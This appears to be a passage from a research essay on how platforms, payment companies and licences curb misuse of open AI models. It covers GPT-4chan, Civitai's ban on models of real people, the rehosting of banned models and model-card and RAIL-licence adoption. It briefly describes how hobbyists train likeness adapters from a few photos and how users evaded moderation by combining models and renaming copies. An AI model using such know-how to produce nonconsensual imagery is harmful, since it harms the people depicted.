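Widder and colleagues write that the project's efforts were having clear effects. Their evidence is that users agreed with the developers' norms and thought the developers were doing all they could. Nobody counted the pornographic videos people made with the software before and after the rules, so the study shows that the project changed its conduct but not whether this affected misuse.

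### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, faced a harsher and more public reaction in June 2022. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on 3.3 million threads from /pol/, a board on the website 4chan known for racism and other abuse. He then used the model to run bots that posted there without disclosing that they were bots. They posted about 15,000 messages in one day, more than a tenth of the board's posts that day, and over 30,000 in total. On 3 June he published a video about the experiment and put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

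Kilcher had taken some precautions. He withheld the code for the bots, and in the model card he warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech and advised strongly against deploying it without strict limits. He also contacted Hugging Face before the release, as Andrey Kurenkov recounted in The Gradient (2022). The company was working on a way to "gate" models, so that users have to meet conditions before downloading them, but the feature was not ready. A Hugging Face employee later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait. Kilcher might well have agreed to use a gate if one had existed, though he could also have asked researchers to email him for a copy.

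The argument began on the model's page. KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, asked why Kilcher had let the model publish so many messages unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, replied that training and testing such a model was fine but objected to free access. Oakden-Rayner proposed a system like those for medical data, in which researchers describe their project and sign an agreement before getting access. Kilcher asked for one concrete harm that people could not already cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words".

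His challenge resembles the face-swapping developers' argument that the technology was inevitable, and it has some merit, because both GPT-J and the 4chan data were already public. But the project had taken Kilcher about three months, and anyone who downloaded the finished model could skip much of that work. He was also asking for proof of harm within days of the release. In Vice's report *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), Os Keyes, a doctoral researcher, said this missed the point, because people can foresee some harms before anyone is harmed.

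Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, disapproved of the experiment on 4chan but at first kept the model online because he thought it might help researchers study toxic language and the weaknesses of existing tests. The company did require clear warnings, and it switched off the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser. Critics pointed out that someone who downloaded the model could generate far more abuse than someone typing into a web page. The company then hurriedly released its gating feature, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards blocked all downloads.

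By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. One user had already copied the supporting files to GitHub and the model to the Internet Archive, and posted the links in the same discussion. The block made GPT-4chan less convenient to obtain and probably stopped some casual users, but it came too late to take the model out of circulation.

On 21 June, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich published an open letter condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model as irresponsible. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) reports that it had 360 signatures by 5 July. Hugging Face had imposed its restrictions about two weeks before the letter was published, so the letter cannot have prompted them. Liang and Reich wanted to establish a norm for other developers, but no one has measured whether the letter did so.

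Kilcher had responded to the main criticisms before the letter appeared. He told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, that the episode was "a prank and light-hearted trolling", and that his critics could name "zero instances of actual harm". He said he had published the model so that others could reproduce his results. On Twitter he joked that people in AI ethics were angry because he had tricked them.

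The letter probably had little influence on Kilcher. Vee notes that he worked outside any institution, so no ethics board had to approve the project, and that most signatories belonged to universities and large technology companies. They could withhold their respect, but he did not need their approval to keep making videos. His own audience mostly liked the project. The video had 143,000 views within about ten days and was his fifth most watched, although he earned no advertising money from it. Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted release but told colleagues that a letter against one independent researcher looked like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. Oakden-Rayner's public criticism drew transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

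The face-swapping developers cared about their reputation partly because Google and GitHub could reduce the project's visitors if it had a bad one. They also wanted their listing and open page back, and could get them by changing how they behaved. Kilcher had already published his video and distributed his model when Hugging Face acted, so the company had little left to bargain with. Hugging Face still listed the GPT-4chan page on his profile in 2025.

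### The rules in 2026

Widder and colleagues had urged platforms to publish clear rules on harmful uses and enforce them consistently. GitHub moved in that direction with *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), which set out a ban on projects designed for, or encouraging, the creation of non-consensual intimate images or disinformation. The company cited the year's elections and a wave of proposed laws. Campaigners were also putting pressure on GitHub, which the National Center on Sexual Exploitation had named on an annual list of offenders two years in a row.

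Developers who commented on GitHub's proposal, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, called it vague, and some doubted that it would work if it exempted general tools such as Stable Diffusion, which people often use for deepfakes. A GitHub employee confirmed the exemption in the discussion and wrote that the aim was to limit the supply of tools "configured for harm to a mass audience". GitHub was in effect accepting the argument that modest obstacles deter unskilled users.

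The developer of DeepFaceLab, another face-swapping program, joined the same discussion to protest. GitHub had told the developer to remove links to mrdeepfakes.com, a site for deepfake pornography, or lose the project's page. The developer replied that the links led only to a forum, and threatened to sell a forthcoming tool instead of publishing it. GitHub's staff said they wanted the research to stay public, with a few changes. The DeepFaceLab page became read-only that November, but people could still copy the code from it in May 2025. The pornography site closed that month because a service provider had cut it off, according to a notice that 404 Media quoted.

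By 2026 GitHub had dropped disinformation from the rule and extended it to language models. The rule now bans projects that are designed for or encourage the creation of sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. GitHub may judge a project by its configuration, marketing, documentation and links, and by the kind of support its maintainers give. The project that Widder and colleagues studied had changed several of these things years earlier. A face-swapping program with no filter can therefore comply if its maintainers describe it carefully and turn away people who ask for help with pornography. A model like GPT-4chan would break this particular rule only if GitHub decided it was meant for extremist propaganda, since the rule does not cover racist abuse in general.

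Hugging Face also prohibits nonconsensual sexual content, and since GPT-4chan it has been able to restrict access to models as well as remove them. But in 2026 it still hosted popular image-editing tools that could undress people in photographs. Like Stable Diffusion on GitHub, a general image editor can be used for abuse even if its description doesn't mention it, so a host has to test such tools as well as read their descriptions to catch them.

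## Payment companies: Civitai's ban on models of real people

GitHub could set conditions for the face-swapping project because the project needed its hosting. Hosting platforms also depend on suppliers, which can set conditions for them. Civitai, the busiest site for sharing open image-generating models, relied on an outside company to process card payments. It lost that service in May 2025 and announced the same week that it would remove every model designed to depict a real person.

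### How a hobbyist copies a likeness

People share two main kinds of model on Civitai. A checkpoint can generate images by itself, while an adapter is an add-on that teaches a checkpoint a new style or face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that the site held 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters in January 2025. Civitai had flagged about 15% of the adapters as depicting real people.

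Most of these adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). An image model consists largely of big grids of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves each big grid unchanged and trains two thin ones, which the program multiplies together and adds to the original. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, two thin grids of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so training needs far less memory. To copy a likeness, a hobbyist collects photographs of someone, captions them with software, and trains the adapter to associate the face with a name or code word. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that some makers used as few as 20 photographs, and one online tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a home computer with a powerful graphics card.

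Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, and were adding almost 2,400 more a month by the end of 2024. In a separate set of about 2,000 models of real people that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

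Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, but it allowed models of them if the sample images were innocent. People got around this rule by downloading one model of a person and another of a sex act, combining them on their own computers, and posting the results elsewhere (Maiberg, 2025, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

### Paid requests for real people

Civitai also let users post "bounties", which were offers to pay someone else to make a model or image. Users paid in Buzz, a virtual currency sold at $1 per thousand. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to find likely requests for depictions of real people, then confirmed 323 by hand. Of these, 289 targeted women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly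 sexual, but the researchers could not see how buyers later used the models.

Civitai displayed a notice on some of these pages allowing only non-sexual, non-commercial use and explaining how the person depicted could request removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the milder requests and 58.3% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones. In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for real people, but users kept posting them, and Ghosh and colleagues could still find some when they wrote their paper.

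Makers earned very little money. Explicit bounties of all kinds paid about $6 on average, and Hawkins and colleagues estimated that makers of celebrity models had earned about $1,500 in tips in total. Most makers must have had other motives, such as curiosity, status or their own use of the models, so threatening their income would probably have achieved little. Civitai was much more exposed to pressure from payment companies because it sold Buzz and memberships by card.

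### The rule changes of April and May 2025

In late April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites. It kept models of real people but made them harder to find and stopped their makers earning money from them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

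These changes did not satisfy the processor. On 20 May, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* that it would soon lose card payments, and the processor left a day earlier than expected. When users asked why Civitai did not reverse the April rules after that, it said that specialist processors had required those rules before they would begin discussions.

Two days later, in its *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people. The ban covered even non-sexual pictures, such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to complete the removal that week.

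Civitai resumed card payments in October through Stripe, a large payment company. In *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai attributed this to its improved moderation, which by then included software for detecting real people's likenesses.

### Payment pressure, law and the press

Civitai's announcement also cited new laws, particularly the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images when notified. The payment partners' condition explains why the ban extended to content that wasn't intimate, such as a fully clothed Indiana Jones, and why the company had to finish within days. The Act explains neither, though it may well have influenced Civitai.

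Most of the evidence for that condition comes from Civitai, which did not name the partners and had a reason to blame outsiders for an unpopular decision. However, Civitai did lose card payments, and it had defended models of real people until then. It also said it hoped to bring the models back once it could verify consent. A second case supports Civitai's account. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a competitor, Tensor.Art, also blamed payment processors when it "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models around July 2025.

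Maiberg partly credits 404 Media's own reporting, which had criticised Civitai since 2023. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, one early investigation led OctoML to stop supplying Civitai with computing power. Civitai responded with new safeguards but kept hosting models of real people, so bad publicity alone was not enough to end the practice. Publicity may have mattered more through its effect on suppliers, since payment companies have their own reputations to protect when a client is linked to nonconsensual pornography. The law could also have worked indirectly, by making payment companies more nervous about their clients.

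Pressure from payment companies best explains the timing and breadth of the ban, though the law and the press probably helped create that pressure. The pressure also led to more change than Civitai's earlier rules did. The company banned bounties for models of real people in 2024 but did not reliably remove them, while in 2025 it deleted tens of thousands of models.

One drawback is that payment companies don't have to distinguish harmful material from merely embarrassing material. Civitai's ban removed political satire along with pornography. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes similar pressure on Itch.io, a site for independent games.

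### Where the banned models went

Civitai users began organising an archive before the ban, when the company first mentioned pressure from its payment processor. They copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face, and someone wrote a program to do this in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared there. Members of r/LocalLLaMA had predicted that models would move to other sites, but not that they would move to Hugging Face, the largest model host.

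Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the known copies amount to about a tenth of them. The true share may be higher, because 404 Media could find only models that the archivists had indexed. But Civitai removed many models sooner than the archivists had expected, and one archivist told others that "many thousands" could no longer be saved.

In Hawkins and colleagues' data, however, the 100 most popular celebrity models made up 0.3% of the total but almost 10% of downloads. If the archivists saved popular models first, a tenth of the models could meet much more than a tenth of the demand.

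The copies were harder to find. Archivists gave them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not reveal them. A user had to know about a separate website, look up the deleted model there, and follow a link to the copy. These steps would be easy for a committed user, but they probably deterred some people who would have downloaded a model they happened to see on Civitai. One prolific maker of nonconsensual images complained on Telegram that the removals "really affect me".

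### What the 2026 measurement counted

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) report the largest later count in *Monet*. They searched eight sites for image models advertised for purposes that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts, and by May 2026 they had found 23,947. Most were for sexual images in general, many others reproduced copyrighted characters, and only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person, so the total doesn't measure how many deepfake models survive. It also counts each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately.

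Wang and colleagues' count of 935 also doesn't show that the number of real-person models fell from over 34,000, because their method would probably miss most models named only after a person and almost all those disguised as "Test model". They searched for 99 keywords, such as "nudify", and then used an AI model to classify the results from their descriptions. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reported an earlier search that found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, but its search terms included "realistic" and "girl", which also match many harmless models.

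Wang and colleagues also found that 997 of the 8,318 models listed on one site, CivArchive, remained available after the original site had banned them. That is 11.99% of the models listed there and about 4% of all the models they found, though their abstract seems to apply the 11.99% to the full total. The 997 include every kind of prohibited model, not just models of real people.

On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, a large number of its listings appeared on CivArchive, an index of models hosted elsewhere that publishes no content rules. Wang and colleagues call this a "mass migration", but it is better described as someone copying listings in bulk, because every CivArchive entry in their data is a copy of a listing on another site. The models themselves could have stayed on Civitai. Developers did not leave in large numbers either, since they uploaded 451 new models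 of the kinds studied to Civitai in April and 446 in May. The copying also took place a month before the ban on models of real people, so it cannot show how users responded to that ban.

The study found that CivArchive's links to Hugging Face led to 942 collections of files belonging to only 424 accounts. About 80% of the collections had no description or an empty one, which makes them harder for visitors to notice and report. Hugging Face could disrupt much of this archive by reviewing a few hundred accounts, although their owners could open new ones.

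### Did the ban reduce the harm?

The evidence suggests that the ban reduced the number of publicly available models of real people and made the rest harder to find. Nobody has shown that it reduced the number of abusive images. Wagner and Cetinic point out that people still have the models they downloaded before the ban, and that anyone with a suitable computer and 20 photographs can train a new one.

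*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) provides the closest evidence on images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three forums from November 2024 to September 2025, looking for the effects of the House of Representatives' vote for the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and the closure of the pornography site MrDeepfakes a week later. To estimate what would have happened without these events, they combined other pornographic sections of each forum into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section beforehand.

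Deepfake activity rose relative to that estimate. One forum's deepfake section had about 737 more posts a week, and a section of 4chan where people request sexual images had about 3,294 more. On the third forum, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by about 103 a week, but the number tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" did not change significantly.

Civitai's ban came less than four weeks after the House vote, so the study cannot separate its effect from those of the other events. The increase on the first forum also began in March, before any of these events. Improving AI tools could explain some of the growth, because they would increase deepfake posting without affecting other kinds of pornography. The results rule out a large fall in activity on these forums after the ban, but activity might have grown faster without it.

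The ban might have had little effect on 4chan partly because many requests there could be met without the ready-made models of celebrities that it removed. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for AI-generated sexual images of someone, usually a private person such as a girlfriend or classmate. Posters often supplied a photograph and asked others to undress the person or swap the face.

Researchers could measure the ban's effect better by searching other sites every month for copies of the deleted models and adding up the downloads. Civitai gives each file a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and Wagner and Cetinic have the deleted models' hashes, so researchers could identify copies. If the number of copies stayed high while downloads collapsed, the ban would have made access harder without removing much of the supply. If downloads on other sites matched Civitai's old figures,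 the ban would only have moved the models elsewhere. Models of fictional characters, which Civitai still allows, could serve as a control for general trends. This method would miss private sharing and any file that someone had altered even slightly, and researchers would have to count newly trained models separately to measure new supply.

### Reaching hobbyists directly

Payment companies had power over Civitai because it needed revenue, but they have almost none over hobbyists who train models at home and give them away. They have more power over those who run small businesses. Wang and colleagues found makers selling models and custom training through sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi, and one network of 668 models advertised 914 completed commissions.

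The problem is most serious for child sexual abuse material, which offenders produce by fine-tuning open models on their own computers. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, include "moderating the hobbyist ecosystem" among the most urgent open problems in preventing it. Hosts can block known abusive models by comparing hashes, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material. But a small change to a file defeats the comparison, and blocking uploads doesn't affect models that people never share. Kale and colleagues want base models to resist harmful fine-tuning, but note that methods for stopping harmful LoRA training in particular are lacking.

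There is little evidence on whether hobbyists would respond to persuasion. Some makers asked users not to generate sexual images with their models but added nothing to prevent it. In one bounty that Ghosh and colleagues describe, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the poster replied that the pictures showed his wife. His reply suggests he felt some need to justify himself, but nobody could check whether it was true or whether she had agreed.

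A campaign would not need to reach many people, because the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues found came from just 2,804 users. Half of these users had uploaded only one model, while a single user had uploaded 975. A private message might work on someone who made one model out of curiosity, but the heaviest uploaders would probably need a ban. None of these studies tested either approach.

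Changing the software that hobbyists use might influence more of them than asking each one to be careful. Many people caption their training pictures automatically, and Wagner and Cetinic found that the most common captioning tools take their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime site with many sexually explicit tags. Among adapters of real people, 42.6% included tags from that vocabulary. A less sexual default vocabulary could make some models less likely to produce nudity that nobody asked for, but it would not stop people who want sexual images, because they can change the setting. Stable Diffusion's optional safety filter shows how weak such a default can be. Of the 1,141 checkpoints that Wang and colleagues found advertised for prohibited or restricted uses, only 45 included the filter, and eight of those came with instructions for switching it off.

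## Model cards and use-restricting licences on Hugging Face

Civitai removed its models of real people within days because it needed a payment company. Hugging Face mostly uses gentler ways to encourage developers to take care. It asks them to describe each model's risks in a model card, and many developers attach a licence that forbids harmful uses. Neither step takes long or stops the developer from publishing. Both are public, so researchers have been able to count them across hundreds of thousands of models.

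### What a model card asks for

The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short, standard descriptions of trained models. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file that the site displays as the model's front page. Its template has sections on intended uses, training, evaluation, environmental impact, and "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", along with instructions for getting started. In the evaluation section, developers report their tests, methods, and results. Hugging Face recommends testing for bias and other weaknesses as well as accuracy, and reporting the findings in the risks section. For a model that looks for skin cancer in photographs, a good card might warn that nearly all the training pictures showed pale skin, that the model missed more cancers on dark skin, and that nobody should use it in place of a doctor.

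Developers can skip all of this and leave visitors a blank page. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023), who worked at Hugging Face, argued that model cards had become a kind of norm and could change models as well as their documentation. A developer who expects to report how well a model works for each social group has a reason to make it work equally well for all of them. Most researchers have instead measured whether developers write anything at all.

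### How many developers describe risks

Model cards have become more common. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found them on 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models, or 43%, in October 2022. The models with cards drew 90.5% of all downloads. By 2025, 67% of 1.86 million models had cards, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025).

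Far fewer cards include any safety information. For *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues collected records of 700,072 projects in June 2024 and kept the 456,545 that someone could readily run or build on. Individuals had contributed about 88% of these projects. Only 15.9% of the projects documented any evaluation, and 2.2% documented risks or limitations.

Liang and colleagues had found a limitations section in 17.4% of cards, far above 2.2%. Part of the gap arises because they counted only models with cards, and as a share of all models their figure is about 7.5%. Placeholder text probably explains much of the rest. Some training tools create a card automatically and put "More Information Needed" under its headings, or add a stock sentence that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model", without naming any. A program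 that searches for words such as "limitations" will probably count such a section as filled in. Chakraborti and colleagues discarded these stock phrases and report that this left far fewer risk sections than the earlier study had counted, even among models with cards. The two studies also covered different dates and sets of models, so placeholders may not account for the whole difference.

Figures from 2026 are higher, but they cover more popular models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2.9 million on the site, and used software to convert their documentation into a standard list of fields. The lists included limitations for 16.7% of the models, a safety-risk assessment for 9.8% and a named licence for 73.1%. The software may have missed risks that developers described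 in ordinary prose. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 cards of popular models and found information about intended use, limitations or risks in 12. Neither result shows that documentation has improved since 2024, because popular models already had fuller cards. In 2022, 39% of the top 100 cards had a limitations section.

Even a completed section can tell the reader little. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's design, computing requirements and performance. Many also mentioned safety testing, bias or limitations, but rarely in depth. In the 2022 data, only 8.1% of the completed sections on uses discussed misuse or unsuitable uses.

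### Sections that software can fill in

The environmental-impact section shows how a tool's default can add information to model cards. Liang and colleagues found this section in 639 of the 32,111 cards, and in 542 of those (84.8%) the text matched what two model-building tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, write automatically. The tools track the carbon emissions from training and put the figure in the card. Without those 542 sections, only 97 cards (0.3%) would have covered environmental impact. The share of cards with this section was rising, while the shares with sections on limitations, evaluation and uses were falling.

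AutoTrain is also one of the tools that fill the risks section with placeholders. Software can measure the computation it has just run, but it cannot determine who might misuse a user's model. Defaults therefore work well for facts that a program can collect, but elsewhere they can do some harm by making an empty section look finished. Chakraborti and colleagues recommend more accessible testing tools. A tool that ran a standard bias test and entered the result could automate part of the risks section too.

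Automatically generated text is especially common in the cards of models adapted from someone else's. Laufer and colleagues found that, on average, the original model's card was about twice as long as the adapted model's, and that about 30% of adapted models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Some of this brevity and automation is reasonable, since a developer who makes only small changes has little to add. But fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, so the original card's description of the risks may no longer be accurate.

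### Which developers write about risks

Chakraborti and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish projects with a risks section. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature relates to the odds of an outcome while holding the other features constant. The analysis required each model's size and training data, which few developers publish, so it included only 7,092 models. The abstract and introduction give the number as 7,902, probably because someone swapped two digits, since the analysis and results table use the lower figure. Among these models, those with a documented evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of documenting risks.

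The researchers then looked at 789 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models by average score on six tests. Models with higher scores were less likely to have a risks section.

Models that scored one standard deviation higher on accuracy (the standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are) had about 53% lower odds of documenting risks. These odds are the chance that a model documents risks divided by the chance that it doesn't. The accuracy coefficient was −0.763. It applies to the logarithm of the odds, so it multiplies the odds themselves by e^−0.763, or about 0.47. Of the 789 models, 8.7% documented risks, which gives odds of 0.087/0.913, or about 0.095. An accuracy score one standard deviation higher would lower those odds to 0.044, which corresponds to a chance of about 4.3%, roughly half the 8.7% chance for a typical leaderboard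 model.

Larger teams documented risks more often. An increase of one standard deviation in team size, measured on a logarithmic scale, was associated with nearly three times the odds of documented risks among leaderboard models and about 21% higher odds in the larger sample of 7,092. Companies' models had about 81% lower odds on the leaderboard, which is surprising because companies have more to fear from regulators and lawsuits, but the larger sample showed no clear difference. Models trained on medical data were no more likely than others to come with a discussion of risks.

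These findings do not prove that competition makes developers careless or that adding a colleague makes them careful. The developer of a high-scoring model may have lightly adapted a well-known model and relied on the original card to document the risks, and the analysis did not account for whether a model was an adaptation. Large teams may also take on projects that attract scrutiny. Only about 69 of the leaderboard models documented any risks, and the analysis used 24 variables to explain which ones did, so the individual estimates could easily change with new data. Chakraborti and colleagues did not assess the quality of the risk sections.

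Emissions reporting was also associated with far higher odds of documenting risks, and the paper treats it as a sign of a developer's general ethical awareness. That interpretation is less certain because software wrote most of the emissions sections in 2022.

### An experiment on downloads

Developers may worry that a frank list of a model's flaws will drive users away. If good documentation attracted users instead, developers would have a selfish reason to write it. Liang and colleagues wrote model cards for other people's models to test whether better documentation attracts users.

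The researchers chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, all created in 2021 or 2022. Each had either no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards averaging about 600 words, which took 40 minutes each. The team added 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the following week. For comparison, they randomly selected 92 models that met the same criteria and left their cards unchanged. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change.

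The researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the treated group:

Y = β₀ + β₁·Treated + β₂·After + β₃·(Treated × After)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the change, so every model starts at about 1. "Treated" equals 1 for models that received a card and 0 for control models, and "After" equals 1 for the later weeks and 0 for the earlier ones. β₂ is the change among the control models, and β₃, the effect of interest, is the additional change among models that received a card.

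In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% among models with new cards and 2.4% in the control group, a negligible difference. In the second batch, downloads of models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group's downloads did not change significantly. Across all 42 models with new cards, the average rise was about 12%, nearly all of it from the 16 models in the second batch.

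Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the three weeks after the change included Thanksgiving (24 November) for both batches, and the control models were measured over the same holiday. With so few models, chance could explain much of the difference between the batches. The researchers call for larger randomised studies.

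Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that writing about risks attracts users, because the new cards also explained more fully what each model did and how to run it, and people may have responded to that instead. Wu and colleagues found that among 66,909 models, the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples and more links to papers and software. This fits the explanation that people value instructions, but developers of popular models also have more reason to write a good card. A better test would add full cards to two groups of models and leave the risks section out of one group.

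The experiment also suggests that having outsiders write model cards would improve documentation and take little work. At 40 minutes a card, one person would need about a year to cover the 2,875 models that accounted for half of the site's downloads in the records described earlier. In 40 minutes, an outsider could explain how to use a model but could hardly test how it fails.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

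A licence can prohibit uses that a model card can only advise against. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) made an early case for adding such prohibitions to AI licences. Ethical guidelines depend on goodwill, but developers could write their own view of responsible use into licence terms that a court might enforce. The resulting licences became known as Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL.

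Use-restricting licences became popular through two 2022 releases, the image generator Stable Diffusion and BigScience's language model BLOOM. Stable Diffusion's makers said they had chosen a licence "to prevent misuse and harm". BLOOM's licence forbids uses such as breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Pistilli and colleagues describe how an ethical charter, a licence and a model card can support one another in a project like BigScience. The charter states the group's values, the licence makes some of them binding, and the card supplies the technical facts that people need to apply them.

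*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared seven use-restricting licences, including Meta's for its Llama 2 model, and found 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some mentioned medical or military uses.

The popular OpenRAIL versions let anyone use, change, share or sell a model, provided that the restrictions go with it. Suppose Ana releases a language model under an OpenRAIL licence that bans harassment. Ben fine-tunes it to answer legal questions. He may charge for the result, but he has to include Ana's restrictions in his own terms. Carla, who builds a chatbot on Ben's model, has to do the same, so the ban applies to her even if she has never heard of Ana. The GPL, the licence of the face-swapping project, passes on users' freedom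 in the same way. However, if Ben leaves the restrictions out, Carla may never learn that they exist.

Developers adopted RAIL licences quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 models under them in September 2022, about 1% of models with a licence. The number rose to 4,035 (10%) by January 2023 and 41,700 (24.0%) by January 2024, when only the permissive Apache licence was more common. By downloads, though, RAIL licences came fourth. Many developers who used them had probably not weighed up the options, since anyone who shared an adapted version of Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions. This is also why the licences were most common among image generators.

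The share seems to have fallen since January 2024, when RAIL and Llama 2 licences together covered about 26% of licensed models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a broader category of machine-learning licences covered 114,797 models, or 19.0%, in April 2025. The comparison is rough because the two studies sorted licences differently, but the number of models under such licences had clearly grown, though more slowly than the site as a whole.

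### The case for restrictions and the open-source objection

McDuff and colleagues argue that without these licences, small teams, which can't afford custom legal agreements, would have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it. They add that legislation is slow and general, while a developer knows a particular model's weaknesses. For example, a translation model that makes many errors may be fine for chatting with friends but dangerous for medical documents, and its developer can choose a licence that allows the first use and prohibits the second.

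The four developers interviewed had all chosen a use-restricting licence for a prominent project. They said they wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used. They found the terms hard to write, and one said that licensing was "not our expertise". Four adopters can explain why the licences appealed to them, but they can't show how many developers would have withheld a model without one. If a developer would have released the model anyway, a RAIL licence restricts its use without making it any more open.

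Many open-source developers object to use restrictions on principle. The Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open source requires a licence to permit use in any field, so RAIL licences don't qualify. The developers of the face-swapping project believed that their licence prevented them from limiting use. Another objection is practical. Modern software combines many people's work, and a developer who builds on five models with five different lists of restrictions has to obey all of them. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who relies on GPL code may be unable to choose an OpenRAIL licence, and they propose standard clauses to limit the confusion.

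Another difficulty is who decides what counts as harm. Several of the licences forbid using the model to break any national or local law. Taken literally, this would bar a dissident from using it to criticise a government that has outlawed criticism.

These objections matter more if people follow the restrictions. Restrictions that people ignore obstruct very little legitimate work, but they also prevent very little harm.

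### How the restrictions get lost

Most adapted models on Hugging Face keep the original model's licence. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between original and adapted models and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, usually to a less restrictive one. When developers replaced RAIL licences or those of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, they tended to choose permissive ones such as Apache and MIT, which allow any use as long as copies keep the licence text and the copyright notice. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on an adapted model to include a copy of the agreement, yet Apache and MIT were its most common replacements.

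Developers who use a model in their software rarely pass on its restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for programs that used any of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models, checked that each program's code loaded the model, and scanned the project for licences. Among the links between programs and models with a machine-learning licence, only 0.4% involved a program with the same kind of licence. Across models with all kinds of licence, 35.5% of the links (128,568 of 362,424) violated the model's terms under the researchers' rules. In 85% of these violations, the model had a machine-learning licence and the program had a permissive one.

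The 35.5% figure depends heavily on those rules. The researchers also applied two existing sets of rules, which lack the new provisions for machine-learning licences, and these flagged only 1.1% and 3.2% of the links. Under the new rules, a program that uses a restricted model has to include the model's original terms. But many of these programs probably download the model from Hugging Face when they run, and the model's page there still names the licence. It is debatable whether that counts as passing the model on. The 0.4% figure is more informative because it means that people who find a model through someone else's program will seldom see the list of forbidden uses.

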